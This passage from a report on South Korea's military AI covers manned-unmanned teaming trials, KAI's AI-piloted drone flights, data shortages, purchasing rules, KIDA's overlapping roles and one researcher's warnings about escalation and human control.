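Baek and Bae also describe the ministry's four types of unmanned systems. People control the first type directly and choose routes for the second, which includes the Reaper drone. They supervise the third type and approve its actions, as with a "loyal wingman", a drone that accompanies a fighter. The fourth type carries out a whole mission autonomously, and people step in only when necessary. Writing in 2023, Baek and Bae expected supervised teaming to take five to 15 years and missions without an operator to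 take longer. On that schedule, supervised teaming would bring South Korean pilots substantial relief between 2028 and 2038.

### What the army showed in October 2026

The army demonstrated teaming on the ground on 14 October 2026 at Yangpyeong, east of Seoul. The exercise was part of Army TIGER+, a program to turn the army into a manned-unmanned force by 2040. *Recon, suicide drones spot targets, strike in Army's future warfare drill* (Bahk, 2026) describes an attack much like the Apache example. A drone found an enemy position and sent live video to a command post. An AI system recommended weapons, officers reviewed the recommendation, and the battalion commander ordered a 120 mm mortar to fire. Unmanned vehicles and drones later entered a minefield ahead of the soldiers.

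The enemy was simulated, so the exercise showed that the army could carry out these steps but not how well they would work in battle. Army leaders said they still had too few operators and still had to make the systems work together. Major General Lee Kyung-jin wants each operator to run several machines instead of one. Na and Kim raised the same workload problem for pilots, and it will grow as squads receive more drones. Liu reports a plan to increase the number of drones per squad from two to four or five. If each drone needed its own operator, flying them all at once would occupy four or five soldiers in every squad.

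The army is still developing a common network for its drones, robots, sensors and AI systems, according to The Straits Times' *Robots first, soldiers follow* (2026). The army formed an experimental unmanned combat unit in January 2026 and a mixed squad of soldiers and machines in July. Bahk reports that the army plans company-sized trials in 2027 and battalion-sized ones in 2028. These trials could produce the Korean evidence that Na and Kim lacked, if the army publishes the results.

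On 2 November 2026 the ministry also turned the Drone Operations Command, founded in 2023, into a headquarters for drone development and standards. Liu reports that the staff fell from about 280 to 100 and that the new body no longer commands combat units. The army, navy, air force and marines now direct their own drones, and the Joint Chiefs coordinate them. The headquarters is to set common training standards, certify drones and speed up the purchase of commercial models. Na and Kim recommended similar duties, but there is no public evidence that their paper influenced the change. Liu says that in a June policy the ministry blamed overlap between the old command and the services, and called for a redesign based on the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East.

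### The first flights with an AI-piloted drone

By mid-November 2026, KAI had flown an FA-50 light fighter with its AAP, a small jet drone that has an AI pilot. Liu reports that the two aircraft flew 9 to 30 meters apart for about 20 minutes, at an altitude of about 2,100 meters and a speed of about 360 km/h. In a separate test, the AI pilot had flown the drone through threat avoidance and target engagement, according to FlightGlobal's *KAI tests autonomous aerial platform with AI pilot system*.

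The formation flight is an advance in autonomy, but it does not show that South Korea has reached level 4. Liu describes it as the first step of a program in which the FA-50's pilot will only later take command of the drone in the air. KAI planned another formation flight for December 2026 and flights with at least four drones within three years. The technology would then move to the two-seat KF-21 and a stealthier drone called LOWUS. Janes, a defense publisher, reports that the first teaming test of LOWUS is due in 2027, with a pilot directly controlling the drone in flight.

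Companies abroad took that step in May 2026, when a crewed Italian jet, the M-346FA, took control of a Turkish Kizilelma combat drone in flight, as Jennings reports in *Baykar, Leonardo demonstrate CUC-T under K-Swarm programme*. KAI vice president Shin Dong-hak told a forum in October that the company already had crewed aircraft, drones and helicopters but still needed the technology to connect them.

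## What obstacles and risks has KIDA identified in military AI?

KIDA researchers have identified weak data sharing and disconnected networks as obstacles to military AI. In *South Korean Military-AI Integration* (2026), KIDA research fellow Suon Choi also warns that AI could make a crisis with North Korea more likely to escalate. The most detailed evidence on failed data projects and the sharpest criticism of the purchasing rules come from outside the institute. KIDA is part of the system it studies, because it houses the center that ranks military data projects and sits on the committee that approves them.

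### Why military AI runs short of data

An AI system learns from examples, so to recognize a warship it needs many pictures of ships, each labeled with the correct type. The armed forces have to collect most of this data themselves. KIDA researchers wrote about the problem before the institute had a data center. In *Development Direction of the Military Intelligent Platform Infrastructure*, Pyeon and Kim (2022) argue that the military must manage data efficiently and share it easily. They treat the AI platform the military was then preparing as the infrastructure for doing so.

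The data also has to reach the people and machines that need it. In another KIDA paper, *지능형 통합을 위한 국방 모바일 네트워크의 구현 방향 연구* ("Implementing an intelligently integrated defense mobile network"), Koh Hyunho (2025) found that the military had built its mobile networks separately, so they work poorly together and their performance is limited. Koh proposes a shared 5G core, common rules for connecting different networks and several layers of security.

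Bae Hack-young (2024), who is at the Korea National Defense University and not KIDA, writes in *지능화 전장을 대비한 국방 데이터 관리 발전방향* ("Force development for defense data in the AI era") that many military AI projects of the early 2020s concentrated on algorithms. The military realized only later that it lacked data to train them.

| Project or data set | Data needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Navy ship identification, 2021–2022 | Labeled pictures of ships, including North Korean ones | Too few photographs, inaccurate 3D substitutes and slow labeling by hand; the project never reached the AI stage |
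| Forecasts of demand for spare parts | Records of equipment failures | Too few failures to learn from |
| Records from the army's combat training center | Labels showing what each number measured | Unusable without labels; conversion had begun by 2024 |
| Reading of military X-rays | Images of lung disease and common fractures | Plenty of images; Bae counts it as a success |

The one success used data that hospitals produce every day in peacetime. Pictures of North Korean ships are rare, and data from a war would be rarer still, so AI may be hardest to build for the combat tasks where the military most wants it.

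A shortage of data can also hide a failure. Bae reports that a weapon system passed its evaluation on made-up data, because no real test data existed, and then performed poorly with the military's own data. Bae does not name the system or give its scores, so outsiders can't judge how large the difference was.

Some data exists but is hard to use. The military stores classified data separately and destroys it when its protection period ends, so nobody can train a model on it later. People carry other files between systems on portable drives. Security rules separate military networks from the internet, so analysts can use only the software and computers inside them. Bae wants the ministry to move in three steps toward commercial networks and cloud services, as the US military has done. Under this approach, the system checks a user's rights at every request for data. Bae considers this safer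 than the current separation, which lets an intruder who gets into the network read everything. But the move would require the military to trust private companies with data it doesn't share now.

### The data center at KIDA and the AI center at the weapons laboratory

The ministry set up the Defense Data Analysis Center within KIDA on 30 January 2023 to plan, manage and analyze military data. According to Bae, who interviewed ministry officials, the center helps choose new data sets by gathering proposals, ranking them, checking the budget and drafting a list. A working group of officials, officers and civilians reviews the list, and a committee under the vice defense minister makes the decision, starting from the center's ranking. The center then updates the ministry's data roadmap.

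The Defense AI Center opened in April 2024 at the Agency for Defense Development in Daejeon, as Defense Innovation 4.0 had promised. The Korea Times' *Korea launches research center in defense artificial intelligence* reports that it had about 110 civilian and military staff. Their job was to develop AI for manned-unmanned teaming and for following events on the battlefield, and to adapt civilian AI for military use. Broadly, the KIDA center plans the data and the Daejeon center builds the AI, although Bae expects the Daejeon center to plan the data for its own models as well.

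Critics have repeatedly blamed slow progress on divided responsibility, according to Suon Choi. The ministry, the acquisition agency, the armed services and the research institutes each handled part of the work. In January 2026 the ministry created a deputy minister's post and a Defense Artificial Intelligence Planning Bureau, which oversees AI policy and data strategy. It is unclear how much of the planning done at KIDA's center the bureau will take over.

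The ministry is also building places where soldiers, universities and companies can work together. It opened the first of five regional AI hubs on 12 October 2026 at Pangyo, south of Seoul (Jhoo, 2026, *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems*). Researchers there will collect data from robots and use it to train the robots for mine clearance, bomb disposal and chemical reconnaissance. A hub at Yongsan in Seoul will use classified data for command and control, and one in Daejeon will work on AI agents. The Busan hub will handle maritime logistics, and the one at Yangjae in Seoul will develop automated target recognition for the air force. Suon Choi describes a related plan for "data safe zones" at five hubs, where companies could analyze military data with identifying details removed.

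Bae expected data to remain scarce while computing power became cheap and plentiful. The forecast for computing power looks optimistic. In October 2026 the ministry began planning a Defense AI Data Center to pool computing resources scattered across the services, as Kang (2026) reports in *육·해·공에 흩어진 GPU 통합…국방AI데이터센터 밑그림 착수* ("Planning starts for a defense AI data center to pool the services' GPUs"). The planning alone will last until the second half of 2027.

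Until recently, South Korea's military used AI mostly for logistics, personnel and finance, according to Lee Na-yeon (2026), *국방 AI, 군사비밀 데이터까지 활용…전군 플랫폼 새로 짠다* ("Defense AI to use classified data on a new military-wide platform"). The government wants to have a common platform for training AI on classified data by 2027, four years after it issued Defense Innovation 4.0.

### KIDA's view of the Pentagon's AI office

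The United States dealt with scattered responsibility by merging the Pentagon's joint AI center, digital service, chief data officer and main analytics platform into the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which opened in June 2022. KIDA researchers Park Jae-hyuk, Kim Jung-oh and Lee Jae-soong discussed the office in issue 2053 of *KIDA Defense Issues & Analyses*, published in August 2025. They were examining how South Korea could improve its command and control by learning from an American concept for connecting forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace.

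Jang and Choi (2026), researchers at a state electronics research institute, summarize the KIDA paper in *AI 시대 미국 국방부 '최고 디지털 및 인공지능 사무소(CDAO)'의 등장과 역할 변화* ("The emergence and changing role of the US defense department's CDAO in the AI era"). By their account, the KIDA paper treats the CDAO as a central means of spreading data and AI throughout American defense. They criticize Korean studies, including KIDA's, for mostly presenting the United States as an advanced model and for looking at single programs or strategies instead of the office's whole role.

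The second complaint is a little unfair, because a paper about command and control didn't need to cover everything the office does. The first is more serious, because describing how the Pentagon organized itself does not show that the arrangement worked, or that it would work in a smaller military with different laws. Na and Kim's paper on teaming has the same weakness, and Jang and Choi don't entirely avoid it. They recommend a single body to lead South Korea's defense AI, but acknowledge that they lacked enough documents on the Pentagon's strategic choices and had to infer them from its reorganizations.

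### Why purchasing rules fit AI poorly

The Ministry of National Defense's *2018 Defense White Paper* (2018) lists acquisition policy among KIDA's research subjects, so the institute studies purchasing rules as well as the feasibility of individual projects.

Such rules suit equipment that stays the same. A buyer can specify a howitzer's range and the number of guns, test a prototype and expect the rest to perform the same way. AI software changes whenever its developers retrain it. An update that makes it better at recognizing tanks might make it worse at recognizing trucks, so the version in service may not behave like the one that passed the test. Cost is also harder to judge, because copying the software costs almost nothing, but labeling data, running computers and retraining the model cost money every year.

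In *AI 조종사 시대 성큼…공군 경쟁력 높일 해법은* ("The age of AI pilots approaches: how to make the air force more competitive"), Han Jeong-ho (2026) reports on an event about AI pilots held on 11 November 2026. Lieutenant Colonel Kim Yong-hwan, of the air force's center for new AI technology, said there that the current system makes it hard to introduce AI weapons. He said officials have to fix performance and quantity in advance, although AI keeps improving and its performance is hard to state precisely. KIDA's defense AI policy research office hosted the event with a civic science group's AI forum, but none of the speakers Han quotes came from KIDA, so the criticism is not a KIDA finding. Kim made it more than three years after the Ministry of National Defense had promised in Defense Innovation 4.0 to rebuild the process so that equipment arrived in time.

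Speakers at an August 2026 seminar also called for changes to budgeting and to how the military requests equipment, as Lee Na-yeon (2026) reports in *국방 AI도 '풀스택'…"예산·소요제기 체계 바꿔야"* ("'Full-stack' defense AI needs new budget and requirements systems"). They wanted the ministry to plan infrastructure, data and command systems together instead of buying AI models separately.

Setting requirements in advance is still useful because testers need a standard that a system can fail to meet. Looser rules would not have made the system that passed on made-up data work any better. The military could instead set a minimum standard, keep some real data hidden from developers and repeat the test after every major update. This would take more data and more testers, and the military lacks both.

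Competitions could help the military evaluate AI before buying it. Korea Aerospace University's 2026 AI pilot contest attracted 290 teams, 16 of which reached the final, where AI pilots competed in air combat. Teams that used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, did relatively well. Im Sang-min, an adjunct professor at the university, wants the air force to link its technical problems to such contests and use a common test environment. Winning a contest still wouldn't show that an AI pilot was ready for service.

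Suon Choi writes that an upgrade to the command system shared by South Korean and American forces will add AI to analyze the situation and support commanders' decisions. The military wants the upgraded system to be operational by 2029, but South Korea hopes to take over wartime command from the United States in 2028. If both dates hold, South Korean commanders will take over before the upgraded system is ready. Choi does not say whether KIDA examined the project.

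### Advising on a plan and judging its projects

KIDA could end up assessing projects that it helped to choose. Bae writes that a June 2024 directive created a committee on defense data and AI that decides which projects the military needs and later reviews their results. A KIDA vice president or an official of similar rank sits on it. KIDA's data center also ranks proposals for new data sets, while other KIDA researchers advise on policy. If one of these projects grew large enough to need a feasibility study, KIDA might have to question a need that its own representative had approved.

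Some safeguards help keep KIDA's different roles from distorting its studies. The committee includes senior ministry officials and the deputy heads of the services, and the institute's research centers are separate. KIDA was to check only the cost of the navy's proposed aircraft carrier, not the need for it. The Agency for Defense Development has a more direct interest than KIDA, because it has a seat on the same committee and builds AI itself. There is no known case of KIDA's roles distorting a study, but outsiders have little chance of spotting one because KIDA publishes only some of its work.

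### Human control and the risk of escalation

Suon Choi, who works at KIDA and has advised the ministry on defense innovation, published her brief with the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a group of former officials and experts that works to reduce nuclear risks. On its page for the brief, the network attributes the opinions to her, so her warnings are not KIDA's official position.

Choi accepts that AI can improve surveillance and help deter North Korea, but she sees three ways it could make a crisis worse:

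- AI that makes mistakes adds to uncertainty, and commanders might respond to an attack that isn't happening.
- Faster decisions leave less time to communicate with the other side before fighting starts.
- An attack on one important network hub could paralyze the whole command system. South Korea or the United States might therefore take a limited attack for the start of a much larger one.

The danger is greatest with nuclear weapons. South Korea plans to use AI to find North Korean missiles, decide faster whether to strike them, and better intercept those that get through. If North Korean leaders believed this would work, they might use their weapons early for fear of losing them. Even an AI system that performs badly could create this danger if the South convinced them it was effective.

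The same belief could also deter them from starting a war. In peacetime, North Korea has little reason to attack with missiles that would probably fail, but in a crisis, leaders who already expect an attack may think it more dangerous to wait. Choi explains how escalation could happen but offers no simulation or historical case to show how likely it is. She also thinks it is too early to say whether AI favors attackers or defenders.

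Choi recommends joint AI safeguards with the United States and, as far as possible, crisis communication with North Korea. She also suggests that AI monitoring of the Demilitarized Zone could reduce false alarms and help both sides check that they are keeping their agreements. That would require the system to avoid the mistakes she warns about. It would also require North Korea to trust data from South Korean sensors, and she doesn't explain why it would. Finally, she proposes that South Korea help write international rules, building on the summit on responsible military AI it hosted in Seoul, and raise AI safety in any future talks with the North.

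The brief does not discuss who would be responsible if AI helped select the wrong target. Jang and Choi distinguish systems that propose an attack for a person to approve from fully autonomous weapons, where it may be unclear who is morally responsible. The army's October 2026 exercise used the first kind: officers reviewed the AI's recommendation and a commander gave the order. But approval gives a person little control if there are only seconds to decide or no way to check the recommendation. Kim Song-hyun, a professor at the Air Force Academy, said at the November event that future pilots should learn during training how far they can trust an AI partner.

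Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), from the Korea Military Academy and other institutions, also want formal rules. In *국방혁신 4.0을 고려한 한국군의 AI적용 및 거버넌스 연구* ("AI and its governance in the Korean military under Defense Innovation 4.0"), they propose controls that reflect the risk of each use and are consistent with international standards. South Korea had planned to pass a defense AI law by mid-2026, according to Suon Choi. The defense ministry was still working toward one in September, Oh (2026) reports in *국방부, '소버린 AI'·국방AI법으로 신뢰 기반 구축 나선다* ("Ministry seeks trust through 'sovereign AI' and a defense AI law").
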